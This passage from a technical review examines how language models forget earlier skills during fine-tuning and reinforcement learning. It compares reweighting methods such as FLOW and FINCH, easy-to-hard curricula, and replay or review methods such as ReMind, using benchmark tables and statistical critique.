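| | Standard fine-tuning | 50.68 | 45.29 | 17.80 | 66.95 |
| | Weight averaging | 54.54 | 53.33 | 34.60 | 57.01 |
| | LoRA | 53.10 | 50.95 | 34.00 | 63.84 |
| | Distance penalty | 53.60 | 51.28 | 33.60 | 66.87 |
| | FLOW | 54.30 | 51.86 | 36.00 | 65.58 |

On the target task, FLOW scored 0.83 points lower than standard fine-tuning for Gemma and 1.37 points lower for Llama, or 11 and 18 questions. Both differences are within one standard error, and the two models kept about 98% and 97% of the gain from standard fine-tuning. The scores for retained abilities improved by much more. Gemma's 10-point advantage on MBPP is nearly four standard errors if the test had 500 problems, as seems likely from the scores. The paper's overall averages do not match its other columns, but FLOW still ranks first for both models on a plain average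 of the four scores.

It is less clear how much of this comes from the weights. Sanyal and colleagues chose each method's learning rate by its GSM8K score, and FLOW ended up with half the rate of standard fine-tuning, which by itself reduces forgetting. The distance penalty, which used the same halved rate, avoided 66% to 90% of the losses from standard fine-tuning, compared with 73% to 100% for FLOW. On MMLU and MBPP, the gaps between those two methods are small enough to be due to chance, especially with one training run each. Standard fine-tuning at the halved rate would have been the right control.

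With FLOW added to LoRA, Gemma scored 47.68% on MMLU, up from 44.28% with LoRA alone, and slightly higher on GSM8K. This comparison is better evidence that weighting the examples helps, if both runs used the same learning rate.

The design is also nearly the reverse of training a model on hard problems and finding that it loses the ability to solve easy ones. Grade-school mathematics was the new skill here, so these results can't show whether FLOW would preserve that skill in a model fine-tuned on competition problems.

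### When the hard examples carry the new skill

Sanyal and colleagues also tried weighting individual tokens by their loss instead of whole examples. Gemma scored 23.73% on GSM8K after training, slightly lower than before, so it had learned nothing useful. Most of the token weights were close to 0 or 1. A language model predicts many tokens with near certainty, so the median loss is tiny. If the median token had a probability of 0.95, a token with a probability of 0.5 would get a weight of about one millionth. The model would then train almost entirely on tokens it could already predict.

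In the image experiments, ResNet-50, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, had 79.0% accuracy on ImageNet before fine-tuning, 76.1% after fine-tuning with FLOW, and 36.9% after standard fine-tuning. Its average accuracy on six new tasks was 5.5 points lower with FLOW than with standard fine-tuning. FLOW compared less well on tasks further from what the model already knew. It was 1.9 points better than standard fine-tuning on dog breeds, many of which are ImageNet categories, but 15.4 points worse on car models, which ImageNet does not distinguish.

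In *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested FLOW on biographies of 200 invented authors, which no model could already have learned. The retained score below is the average change on four general tests, including MMLU and IFEval (which measures instruction following).

| Method | Qwen3-4B, new facts | Qwen3-4B, retained | Llama-3-8B, new facts | Llama-3-8B, retained |
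|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 53.5 | 0 | 52.8 | 0 |
| Standard fine-tuning | 83.5 | −9.6 | 83.3 | −9.0 |
| Standard, low learning rate | 65.8 | −1.5 | 69.5 | −1.4 |
| FLOW | 77.5 | −8.0 | 76.0 | −12.2 |
| FINCH | 83.3 | +0.1 | 84.3 | −1.2 |

With FLOW, the models gained a fifth to a quarter less new knowledge and had little or no protection against forgetting. The scores are consistent with a 400-question test, which would make the shortfalls of 6.0 and 7.3 points slightly more than two standard errors each. Llama's extra forgetting was mostly on IFEval, where it lost 36.9 points with FLOW and 21.7 without. The runs with a low learning rate also suggest that a smaller learning rate explains part of FLOW's success on MetaMathQA.

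Prashant and colleagues propose FINCH, which lowers the learning rate while the loss is high instead of reweighting examples. They prove that the leading term in an upper bound on forgetting per step is proportional to the learning rate times the square root of the batch's loss, and FINCH holds that product steady. The bound may be much higher than the actual forgetting, and it applies to a simpler optimizer than the one used in the experiments. Even so, the scores show that a model can learn from hard examples without much forgetting if it takes smaller steps at first.

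Other researchers disagree about which tokens deserve the weight. *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning* (2025) links the milder forgetting from model-written training data to its smaller number of improbable tokens, and finds a similar benefit from masking such tokens in ordinary data. On the invented authors, however, Prashant and colleagues found that masking left Qwen3-4B at 53.8%, almost exactly where it started. *Self-Specialized Teachers for Domain Post-Training* (2026) takes the opposite approach when training a teacher model for a specialist field, and gives tokens more weight the higher the base model's loss on them:

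$$w_t = (1-\alpha) + \alpha\,\frac{\ell_t}{\bar{\ell}}.$$

Here ℓ_t is the base model's loss on token t, and the bar means the average over the answer's tokens. With α = 1, the tokens in a three-token answer with losses of 0.5, 1 and 2 would get 14%, 29% and 57% of the weight. The reasoning is that high-loss tokens mark the facts and decisions the base model lacks.

Two proposals fall between these positions. *InfoSFT* (2026) favors tokens to which the model assigns a middling probability. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) keeps the weight on tokens where the model is unsure and reduces it where the model is confident, which suppresses cases where the model confidently predicts a different token from the one in the training data.

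*Beyond Log Likelihood* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to reconcile the results. Across eight base models and seven subject areas, giving improbable tokens less weight worked better than the standard loss when the model was already strong in the subject, but worse when it was weak. Hard examples contain most of the new content for a weak model, whereas for a strong one they are partly noise and unfamiliar style. FLOW will therefore probably slow learning when a developer wants to teach competition mathematics to a model that can barely do it.

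### Reweighting data and restoring data

FLOW can only reweight the examples already in the training set, so unlike replay, it cannot add arithmetic to a set that has none.

In the two-weight toy model, halving the weight of the new example makes the first step lower the output on the old example from 1.8 to 1.58 instead of 1.35. Further steps still lower it to 0.9, whereas replaying the old example eventually restores it.

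Developers can still use replay when the original training data is missing. Marek and colleagues found that replay works as well with text generated by the model itself as with the original data. They add that replay allows fast training at a high learning rate without much forgetting, whereas a low rate needs many more steps. To protect arithmetic, a developer could have the starting model solve simple problems and include its correct solutions in the fine-tuning data. Sanyal and colleagues did not compare FLOW with this kind of replay.

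An experiment on image classifiers also suggests that reweighting has limits. In *Not All Forgetting Is Equal*, Daga and Ramu (2026) fine-tuned two small classifiers on retinal scans and bird photographs, and recorded after every epoch which training images each classifier got right. Images that went from right to wrong in one run tended to do so in others, with rank correlations of 0.37 to 0.59. They then tried three alternatives to uniform sampling, which were showing these images more often, starting with easy images, and starting with hard ones. None of the 48 comparisons with uniform sampling showed a significant difference after correction for multiple tests, and the largest differences favored uniform sampling.

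At a temperature of 1, the most urgent image was only 2.7 times as likely to be sampled as the least urgent, which is close to uniform. Daga and Ramu lowered the temperature on the retinal scans until the ratio reached 28, and accuracy still did not improve, so weak prioritization does not explain the result. Prioritization likely failed to help because the classifiers recovered without it. Among images that were ever forgotten, a misclassified one had a 47% to 70% chance of being classified correctly again after the next epoch. Uniform sampling already kept every image in the training data, so there was little to restore.

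This is only suggestive for language models. Daga and Ramu studied images that a classifier switches between getting right and wrong within a single task, and did not test whether the classifiers lost an earlier ability. Their training sets had about 1,400 and 5,100 images, and some runs lasted 50 epochs, while a language model may see each example only two or three times. With three runs per method, they could detect only differences of about four points or more. They also measured accuracy on the task being trained, where FLOW also usually lowers accuracy slightly. FLOW's benefit for ResNet-50 was on ImageNet, which was no longer in the training data.

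## Moving from easy to hard problems in stages

The image classifiers in Daga and Ramu's study trained on every image until the end. A curriculum, which trains a model on easy problems first and harder ones later, lacks that protection. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed curricula for machine learning in 2009, by analogy with schooling, and developers of reasoning models often use them. Every difficulty level appears at some point, so the data as a whole can look balanced, but the mixture changes during training. In the strictest kind of curriculum, each stage contains only one difficulty level, so the model trains only on hard problems in the last stage.

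The two-weight toy model shows this danger. With both weights starting at 0, training on the old example alone brings them both to 1, which gives the correct output of 2. Training on the new example alone then lowers u to 0, and the output on the old example drops to 1. In the reverse order, the model ends up correct on the old example and wrong on the new one. Training on both examples together fits both. The order determines which example the model forgets, but it forgets that example only because the last stage leaves it out.

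A strict curriculum differs from shuffled data both in the order of the problems and in whether easy problems stay in the data until the end, so comparing the two does not show how much each difference matters.

### Bringing easier problems back

*Progressive Mastery* (Wu, Qian and colleagues, 2025) built a separate curriculum for each model, because about 55% of the questions that were easy for one mathematics model were hard for another. Each model answered every training question 16 times, and its share of correct answers determined how difficult the question was for that model. The researchers ranked 9,255 problems from levels 3 to 5 of MATH this way and split them into three equal stages. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the stages in order, using SFT or GRPO.

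They also compared a "naive curriculum", in which each stage contains only its own third of the problems, with a "curriculum review" that adds some easier problems to the later stages. The version with review scored higher, and they conclude that review is crucial for preventing forgetting. However, they describe the added share only as "a small proportion" and show the scores only in a bar chart of overall performance. The experiment therefore supports review in general, but it doesn't show how much to include or whether the improvement came on easy or hard tests.

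Their main results compare the full method with ordinary shuffled training. With SFT, the 7B model averaged 30.2% over five tests with the curriculum and 25.2% without it, but nearly all of that gain comes from nine extra correct answers on the 40 AMC questions. On MATH500, the easiest of the five, it scored 63.0% with the curriculum and 68.8% without. That gap of 29 questions is almost two standard errors, and a hard-only last stage would shift the score in the same direction. The published algorithm trains each stage only on its own third of the data, so it is unclear whether these runs included any review. With GRPO, the full method beat shuffled training by 13.8 points for the smaller model and 2.4 for the larger. When the researchers neither discarded the hardest problems nor added hints to them, the smaller model averaged only 1.6 points above shuffled training, and the larger averaged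 1.5 points below it.

In *YODA* (2024), each stage took 80% of its data from the current level and 20% from the others. The resulting model scored higher on both GSM8K and MATH than one trained on shuffled data. The comparison didn't include a staged run without the 20%, so it can't show what the data from other levels contributed.

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Eliminating Catastrophic Forgetting in the Curriculum Learning of Math Reasoning Tasks*, measured the forgetting itself. They trained three instruction-tuned models with 3 to 7 billion weights on one level at a time, using GSM8K, MATH and a third set of mathematics problems. They tested each level right after its own stage and again at the end. If AP is the average of the first scores and FP the average of the final ones, the relative loss is

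$$\frac{AP - FP}{AP}.$$

(The paper prints the formula with the opposite sign but treats positive values as losses.) Averaged over four runs, the loss was between 0.5% and 2.4%, far smaller than the collapses in earlier sections. Adding a fixed number of random problems from the previous level increased the loss in seven of nine cases. In a separate test with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, reviewing problems from all earlier levels instead of only the previous one cut the average loss from 1.2% to 0.8%. That is less than half a point of accuracy, but it makes sense that the easiest level still needs its own review problems several stages later.

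### A controlled test of ordering

The most careful test of training order is *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (Mordig, Opedal and colleagues, 2026). They generated their own problems so that difficulty would mean the amount of reasoning required and the models could not have seen the problems before. One type of arithmetic problem is a chain of comparisons (such as "Joshua has 5 meters more than Alex") and transfers, in which each step depends on the one before. Another asks for the total of a list of quantities. There are also logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie.

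They trained six models with 0.6 to 9 billion weights, using SFT, GRPO and PPO (an older reinforcement learning algorithm), and gave every schedule the same number of training steps. For the chain problems, the models trained on levels 1 to 5 over 12 passes of 4,096 examples. The last two columns of the table below follow from each schedule's rules.

| Schedule | Content of the last stage | Level 1's share of the whole run | Level 5's share |
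|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled | All levels | 20% | 20% |
| Easy to hard, one level at a time | Level 5 only | 17% | 33% |
| Hard to easy, one level at a time | Level 1 only | 33% | 17% |
| Easy to hard, keeping earlier levels | All levels | 41% | 7% |
| Hard to easy, keeping earlier levels | All levels | 7% | 41% |

This design can separate the effect of the order of difficulty levels from the effect of having each level in the data, because two of the schedules are strongly ordered but still end with every level included. No schedule was consistently better than shuffling. The next table compares shuffling with the strict easy-to-hard curriculum for GRPO on the chain problems, using average accuracies in percent calculated from the published results for each level.

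| Model | Levels 1–5: before | Shuffled | Curriculum | Levels 6–18: before | Shuffled | Curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 64 | 96 | 96 | 8 | 44 | 45 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 83 | 99 | 99 | 51 | 90 | 90 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 81 | 90 | 92 | 30 | 42 | 44 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 98 | 99 | 99 | 77 | 82 | 83 |

Training improved some models by more than 30 points, while changing the order of the problems made a difference of at most 2 points. With 128 test questions per level, the standard error of these differences is up to about 1.7 points. The curriculum's small lead over shuffling on levels 6 to 18 didn't carry over to the list problems, where models with 0.6 to 3 billion weights did equally well or slightly worse with the curriculum.

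The finding about order also held for SFT. But whatever the schedule, SFT sometimes left models worse at unseen, harder levels of the list problems and logic puzzles than they had been before training. Mordig and colleagues used LoRA for SFT but updated all the weights in reinforcement learning, so the two methods differed in more than the loss. Their error bars cover the choice of test questions but not variation between training runs.

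The strict curriculum also caused no visible forgetting. It ended with four passes, or 64 GRPO steps, on level 5 alone, and all four models in the table still scored 98% to 100% on level 1. But a five-step chain contains shorter chains, so a model training on the hardest problems still practices the skills that the easiest ones need. Competition geometry doesn't contain grade-school word problems in the same way. Hard-only training should therefore be safest on nested problems like these chains.

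### When the last stage matters

Ding and Ye (2026), in *Understanding Curriculum Learning in Large Language Models via Cross-Difficulty Optimization Dynamics*, propose a way to check in advance whether a hard last stage will preserve easier skills. If g_i is the gradient for an easy level and g_j the gradient for a hard one, they calculate

$$\mathrm{Re}(i,j) = \frac{g_i \cdot g_j}{g_i \cdot g_i}.$$

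A value of 1 means a small step on the hard level helps the easy level as much as training on the easy level directly, and a negative value means the step hurts it. At the starting weights of the toy model in the first section, the value is −0.18/0.08, or −2.25.

They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with SFT on Sudoku, synthetic arithmetic and code. They compared shuffling, a strict curriculum, and a half-and-half curriculum that replaced half of each stage with random problems from all levels. Transfer from hard to easy was strong in Sudoku, where the strict curriculum scored highest (20.5%, compared with 19.0% for half-and-half and 16.4% for shuffling). Transfer was weaker in the other two tasks, where half-and-half did best on arithmetic (39.0%, compared with about 35% for the other two) and shuffling did best on code. This fits the theory, but the arithmetic lead is eight questions out of 200, less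 than one standard error. Only the Sudoku gap between the strict curriculum and shuffling is more than two standard errors.

The order of training problems has a clearer effect with natural mathematics problems. In *What Makes a Good Curriculum?*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained three base models on the same 20,000 MetaMathQA problems, either sorted by number of reasoning steps or shuffled. Each test had 512 questions.

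| Model | GSM8K: shuffled | Easy to hard | Hard to easy | MATH: shuffled | Easy to hard | Hard to easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 53.5 | 54.3 | 56.1 | 21.7 | 25.8 | 19.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 60.4 | 59.8 | 65.6 | 18.8 | 16.4 | 17.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.5 | 60.4 | 70.9 | 18.6 | 21.9 | 20.3 |

All three models did best on GSM8K when training ended with the easy problems. For Llama, the gap between the two orders is 10.5 points, more than three standard errors. On MATH, two of the three did best when training ended with the hard problems. This is probably because MetaMathQA draws on both GSM8K and MATH, so sorting by reasoning steps also partly sorts the problems by source, and the model ends up tuned to whichever source came last. These were base models still learning the task, so the scores show uneven learning and can't establish forgetting. The pattern also depends on how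 difficulty is measured. When Jia and colleagues sorted problems by how improbable the text was under the model, Llama and Gemma did better on GSM8K with the easy-to-hard order. *Ladders of Thought* (2026) likewise reports that easy-to-hard training beat random order and that the reverse did worst.

The largest losses on easy problems come from reinforcement learning. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning from Easy to Hard Tasks Improves LLM Reasoning*, Parashar, Gui and colleagues (2025) divided several tasks into four difficulty levels, trained models with GRPO, and reported results for each level separately. In one task, Countdown, the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, and a problem with only two numbers is mostly plain arithmetic.

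| Model and test | Before | All levels mixed | One level at a time | Gradual shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Countdown, easiest level | 16.0 | 96.1 | 57.7 | 97.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Countdown, hardest level | 0.1 | 18.1 | 31.5 | 41.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Countdown, easiest level | 37.1 | 99.9 | 17.2 | 95.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Countdown, hardest level | 0.0 | 47.9 | 11.2 | 46.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MATH, easiest level | 40.1 | 87.2 | 86.2 | 85.3 |

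After the strict curriculum, Llama solved fewer than half as many of the easiest Countdown problems as it had before training. On MATH, Qwen scored only one point lower with the same kind of curriculum than with mixing.

The gradual schedule complicates the idea that easy problems must stay to the end. It samples level k, numbered from 0 to 3, with probability proportional to

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{(x_t - k)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right), \qquad x_t = 3\,(t/T)^{\beta},$$

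where t/T is the fraction of training completed. With β and σ both at 0.5, the settings behind Qwen's Countdown scores, the easiest level makes up less than 1% of the data by a quarter of the way through, and almost none at the end. Yet Qwen still solved 97.9% of the easiest problems. A sharper version of the schedule, with σ at 0.25 and β at 0.75, spends its last tenth almost entirely on the hardest level, much like the strict curriculum, and Qwen kept 95.7%. Results this different from such similar endings suggest that the length of each stage, or luck in a single run, matters as much as whether easy problems are present.

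*Forge* (2026) addresses the same risk differently, by repeating the easy, medium and hard stages several times, with new problems each time. Each cycle still ends with only hard problems, but for a fixed amount of training, more cycles make each stretch without easy problems shorter.

### Easy problems for SFT, hard ones for RLVR

Many developers already train in two stages, SFT then RLVR, so they could divide their data between the stages by difficulty. *DeReason* (Hu, Wang et al., 2026) did this with Qwen3-4B-Base. An instruction-tuned model of the same size rated each question from 1 to 5 for how much reasoning it required. Questions rated 4 or 5 went to RLVR, and the rest went to SFT, with worked answers from another small Qwen model. The rationale is that SFT teaches broad knowledge efficiently, while reinforcement learning lets a model go beyond its teacher on hard problems.

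The table shows results for WebInstruct-Verified, a collection of mostly science questions. SuperGPQA is a very large graduate-level test, and BBEH is a harder successor to the BBH puzzles.

| Training | MMLU-Pro | GPQA-Diamond | SuperGPQA | BBEH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 68.6 | 46.8 | 38.4 | 13.5 | 41.8 |
| SFT on easy questions, then SFT on hard | 68.6 | 45.6 | 38.2 | 13.0 | 41.4 |
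| SFT, then RLVR, split at random | 68.6 | 47.8 | 39.4 | 15.8 | 42.9 |
| SFT on easy questions, then RLVR on hard | 68.4 | 50.0 | 40.2 | 16.7 | 43.8 |

Splitting by difficulty beat the random split by 0.9 points on average. The largest gap, on GPQA-Diamond, amounts to about four questions. The gap on SuperGPQA is 0.8 points, but with tens of thousands of questions, that is about two standard errors. Adding RLVR at all improved the average by 1.1 points over SFT alone, so how the data was split mattered about as much as the extra stage. An ordinary two-stage curriculum within SFT (second row) did no better than SFT alone.

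The split also changed the subjects in each stage. Mathematics made up about 78% of the questions rated 4 and 96% of those rated 5, while the easier questions covered history, biology, business and psychology. A random split gives RLVR a much broader mix of subjects, so the comparison can't separate the effect of difficulty from that of concentrating on mathematics.

Hu and colleagues also tracked GPQA-Diamond scores during RLVR. When they started from an SFT model, the score gradually declined during training on lower-rated questions, but not on those rated 4 or 5. They report no such before-and-after scores for an easier test, so the experiment doesn't measure whether RLVR made the model forget easier material. They note that their method gained little or scored slightly below SFT alone on easier benchmarks such as MMLU-Pro. On MMLU-Pro, it was behind by 0.2 points in this experiment and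 0.4 with a second dataset, both within one standard error. On MATH500, it was ahead by 1.5 and 0.6 points. Ending with only questions rated 4 or 5 therefore left no detectable deficit against SFT alone on either test.

Some developers remove easy problems from RLVR. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), Nvidia dropped every problem that the model already solved on all attempts, then moved gradually from problems it usually solved to ones it usually failed. Problems the model always solves provide no training signal under GRPO, but once they are removed, training can't correct the model if it later starts getting them wrong. When progress stalled, Nvidia measured success rates again and built a new curriculum from the results, which could bring back some of the dropped problems.

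## Solved problems that become unsolved during reinforcement learning

Nvidia removed solved problems on purpose, but under GRPO, solved problems don't directly affect the weights even when they stay in the data. Training on other problems keeps changing the weights, so the model can start failing a problem it had mastered.

### How even sampling turns into a curriculum

When all eight answers in a group are right, each one scores 1 − 1 = 0 and the problem contributes no reward gradient. This changes the effective data mixture and can create an unplanned easy-to-hard curriculum in RLVR, even if the developer draws every problem equally often. Suppose half the problems are easy and half are hard, and the model initially solves the easy ones 50% of the time and the hard ones 2% of the time. A group of eight attempts is useful if it contains both right and wrong answers, because it then provides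 a reward gradient. This happens for 99% of groups on easy problems and 15% on hard ones, so the easy half supplies 87% of the useful groups. Once the success rates reach 99% on easy problems and 30% on hard ones, only 8% of the easy groups are useful, compared with 94% of the hard groups, and the easy half supplies only 8% of the useful groups.

If the model's success rate on the easy problems falls to 90%, 57% of their groups become useful again, and training can correct the decline. But this works only if those problems appear again in training, and a single pass through a large dataset includes each problem only once.

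Many developers strengthen the drift with a filter from *DAPO* (2025), a popular variant of GRPO. The filter discards groups whose answers are all right or all wrong and draws more problems until the batch is full. Adding it raised the AIME 2024 score of a 32-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model from 42% to 50%, but according to *Reinforce-Ada* (2025), it also concentrates training on a narrow band of medium difficulty.

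In *MCPO*, Liao, Gao and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how quickly a model starts to get solved problems wrong. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems, having it generate 16 answers to each. Problems it answered correctly all 16 times eventually made up about a quarter of each batch. After one more training step, the model's accuracy on those problems was about 95%.

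Some of that drop is luck, because a model can get 16 out of 16 on a problem that it sometimes fails. If true success rates were spread evenly between 0% and 100%, problems with a perfect score would average 94.4% when the model was sampled again, even with no change in its weights. Liao and colleagues found that most problems have success rates near one end or the other, so luck probably doesn't explain the whole drop. Sampling the unchanged model twice would measure how much of the drop is due to luck.

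The proposed remedy penalizes the model for changing its token probabilities on solved problems by more than a small margin. The penalty alone raised the AIME 2024 score from 40.0% to 44.2%, a gain of little more than one question.

### Separating gains from losses

To separate gains from losses, Shen, Milani and colleagues, in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, track the model's chance m(q, t) of solving each problem q at each checkpoint t (a saved copy of the model). They write m*(q, t) for the highest chance reached so far. Attained gain G and unrecovered loss F are averages over all the test problems:

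$$G(t) = \text{avg}_q\,[m^*(q,t) - m(q,0)], \qquad F(t) = \text{avg}_q\,[m^*(q,t) - m(q,t)].$$

Subtracting F(t) from G(t) cancels m* and gives the net change in average accuracy. An invented example with two problems shows how much that net change can leave out.

| Problem | Start | Best | End | Attained gain | Unrecovered loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 100% | 50% | 20 | 50 |
| B | 10% | 90% | 90% | 80 | 0 |
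| Average | 45% | 95% | 70% | 50 | 25 |

Average accuracy rises by 25 points, although the model now fails problem A half the time. Unrecovered loss is a broader measure than a comparison with the starting model because it also includes skills the model gained during training and then lost.

This loss is also easy to overestimate, because the best of several noisy scores tends to be inflated by luck. Suppose a model keeps a constant 50% chance of solving a problem and gives 160 answers at each of ten checkpoints. Its best score will average about 56%, so the model would seem to have lost 6 points. Shen and colleagues offer a correction that uses half of the answers to choose the best checkpoint and the other half to measure the score there. This can underestimate the loss, but on average it does not create one from noise.

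Luck matters even more in *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025), where each checkpoint gives one answer per question. Li, Xu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and saved eight checkpoints. The last one solved 33.8% of GPQA-Diamond, but at least one checkpoint correctly answered 74.7% of the questions. They count the 40.9-point difference as forgetting. Each question has four options, though, so eight random guesses would include a correct answer on 90% of questions. On MATH500, where guessing is much less of a problem, the difference was 15.8 points.

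### The same answers in a different order

To test whether the order of training causes forgetting, Shen and colleagues collected the correct answers that had received a positive score during GRPO runs. They then used SFT to train two fresh copies of each starting model for one pass through these answers, one copy in the original order and the other in random order. The logic puzzles are about knights and knaves, and the mathematics test has 600 problems.

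| Task and model | pass@1, original | pass@1, shuffled | pass@64, original | pass@64, shuffled | Loss, original | Loss, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, Qwen2.5-3B | 51.0 | 47.9 | 79.6 | 79.2 | 9.5 | 7.2 |
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-3B | 23.2 | 26.0 | 51.9 | 59.4 | 7.9 | 3.6 |
| Mathematics, Llama 3.2 3B | 21.5 | 22.2 | 46.8 | 52.1 | 7.3 | 4.4 |
| Code, Qwen2.5-3B | 66.1 | 64.8 | 84.7 | 85.1 | 4.7 | 2.9 |
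| Code, Llama 3.2 3B | 53.2 | 57.0 | 71.2 | 77.6 | 12.4 | 4.3 |
| Code, Qwen3-1.7B | 61.7 | 62.8 | 77.6 | 79.3 | 7.3 | 2.8 |

Unrecovered loss was higher with the original order in all six cases. For Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics, unrecovered loss was more than twice as high with the original order, and pass@64 was 7.5 points lower, a difference of 45 problems, or about 2.5 standard errors on the cautious estimate. Most of the differences in pass@1 are small enough to be due to chance.

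On the logic puzzles, pass@1 was 3.1 points higher with the original order than with shuffling, but this difference is only about one standard error on 500 puzzles. With the original order, the model lost 2.3 points more, but its attained gain was 5.4 points higher. One possible reason for the advantage is that large puzzles use the same deductions as small ones, much as the long chains in Mordig and colleagues' curriculum experiments contained shorter ones.

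The extra loss does not seem to come mainly from solved problems dropping out of the later data. Shen and colleagues repeated the experiment with the answers from all-correct groups put back in, which should have reduced the loss in the original-order runs if missing easy problems were the main cause. The loss changed little, going from 7.9 to 8.1 points for Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics, from 9.5 to 8.7 on the logic puzzles, and from 12.4 to 12.5 for Llama on code.

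Something else about the order must therefore matter. As a model trains, it increasingly repeats the methods that have earned rewards, so its late answers may be narrower in style than its early ones, even on the same problem. A run that kept the original order of the problems but drew each answer from a random point in training would separate the effect of this change in the answers from the effect of problem order.

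### Replaying correct answers

Shuffling is impossible in real RLVR because the model hasn't generated the later answers yet. A developer can instead store correct answers and train on them again, which lowered unrecovered loss in all six of the original-order runs above. In the RLVR version, Shen and colleagues add an SFT term with a weight of 0.1 to the GRPO objective, so that each step also makes some stored answers more likely.

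They choose which problem to replay with probability proportional to

$$(1 - \tilde p)\, c,$$

where p̃ is the model's success rate the last time it attempted the problem. The factor c drops to 0 after a replay and climbs back to 1 over one pass through the data. A problem with two correct answers out of eight starts with a priority of 0.75, and one with seven out of eight has 0.125. A problem with eight out of eight has a priority of zero, so this rule mostly protects rare successes. It would do little for elementary problems until the model attempted them again and failed.

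| Task and model | pass@1: before | GRPO | With replay | pass@64: before | GRPO | With replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, Qwen2.5-3B | 6.5 | 93.4 | 96.6 | 76.4 | 98.0 | 100.0 |
| Letter puzzles, Qwen2.5-3B | 0.4 | 31.8 | 58.6 | 22.4 | 31.8 | 59.4 |
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-3B | 15.5 | 23.1 | 25.5 | 63.6 | 54.0 | 62.7 |
| Mathematics, Llama 3.2 3B | 12.3 | 19.7 | 19.9 | 60.2 | 42.7 | 57.8 |
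| Mathematics, Qwen3-8B-Base | 23.7 | 34.4 | 41.3 | 77.3 | 68.8 | 75.5 |
| Code, Llama 3.2 3B | 23.8 | 60.5 | 59.6 | 80.8 | 69.8 | 77.9 |

The effect is clearest in the largest model. With plain GRPO, Qwen3-8B-Base had an attained gain of 28.2 points on mathematics but an unrecovered loss of 17.5. Replay reduced the gain to 22.1 and the loss to 4.5, raising the net improvement from 10.7 points to 17.6. Pass@1 also rose in the Qwen2.5-3B and Llama runs on mathematics, but by too little to rule out chance.

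On mathematics and code, plain GRPO raised pass@1 but lowered pass@64 below its starting value, and replay prevented most of that drop. The measures can move in opposite directions because they weight changes in a problem's success rate differently. If a model's success rate on a problem falls from 5% to zero, pass@1 on that problem falls by 5 points and pass@64 by 96. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives* (2026) similarly explains the usual pattern as the result of RLVR pushing some problems toward certain success and others toward certain failure.

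Such losses can also come from luck in sampling. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) checked this by sampling 256 answers per problem before and after RLVR. If a problem had five correct answers before and none after, the chance that luck alone produced that split is about 3%. Among the problems the model stopped solving, 32 had at least five correct answers before training. Of the 70 it newly solved, only three had at least five correct answers afterward, so the losses are better established than the gains.

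In the letter puzzles, where the model works out which digit each letter stands for, forgetting halted learning. The starting model solved 22.4% of the puzzles at least once in 64 attempts, but its average success rate was 0.4%. During plain GRPO, it stopped finding correct answers to many of the training puzzles, and the share that gave a useful group quickly fell to zero. The final model solved 31.8% of the test puzzles and failed the rest in all 64 attempts. Replay kept some successes available and nearly doubled the score. Unrecovered loss was only 0.2 points with plain GRPO, so this measure barely captures the loss of rare successes.

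A more common safeguard penalizes the model for making predictions that differ from the starting model's. In Shen and colleagues' runs on mathematics, this penalty limited learning and still allowed more forgetting than replay did. The penalty can't directly protect a skill the model learned during training, because the starting model never had that skill.

### Reviewing solved problems

In *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe ReMind, a method that stores problems instead of answers. The model attempts solved problems again so that GRPO can correct any new failures. The researchers trained Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, which accepts images as well as text, on 123,000 problems that a smaller reasoning model had failed in all four attempts. The training set was therefore hard-only for the smaller model, but the larger model soon solved many of the problems.

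The method works as follows:

1. The model writes eight answers to each of the 256 problems in a batch.
2. When all eight answers to a new problem are right, the problem joins a review queue with probability 25%.
3. At every fifth step, problems from the front of the queue replace up to 10% of the new ones in the batch, which comes to about 2% of all the problems the model trains on.
4. The model writes eight new answers to each review problem. If all are right, the problem leaves the queue. If any are wrong, the problem goes to the back of the queue.

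When the model answers a previously solved problem correctly in some attempts and incorrectly in others, the problem gives a useful gradient again, so the same training step that reveals the errors also helps correct them. The queue adds about 3% to the running time.

In one audit, 269 of 1,275 reviews, or 21%, gave a mixture of right and wrong answers. Qin and colleagues describe these as partial regression, but the count alone doesn't show that the model got worse. A model with a constant 97% chance of solving each problem would fail at least one attempt out of eight about 22% of the time. (The count is of reviews, and some problems came up more than once.)

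Another of their experiments provides better evidence. Starting from the same checkpoint, they reviewed a set of solved problems either immediately or after a delay of 5 to 40 steps. The longer the delay, the further the unreviewed problems fell behind the reviewed ones in the share answered correctly all 16 times. Part of that gap could come from improvement on the reviewed problems, so it is an upper estimate of the decline on the others.

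The table shows the average score on eight tests of reasoning about images.

| Training | Share of review | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 57.88 |
| GRPO | 0% | 60.25 |
| GRPO, repeating random earlier problems | 2% | 62.92 |
| GRPO, repeating random solved problems | 2% | 62.40 |
| ReMind | 1% | 62.98 |
| ReMind | 2% | 64.06 |
| ReMind | 4% | 63.19 |
| ReMind | 10% | 62.83 |

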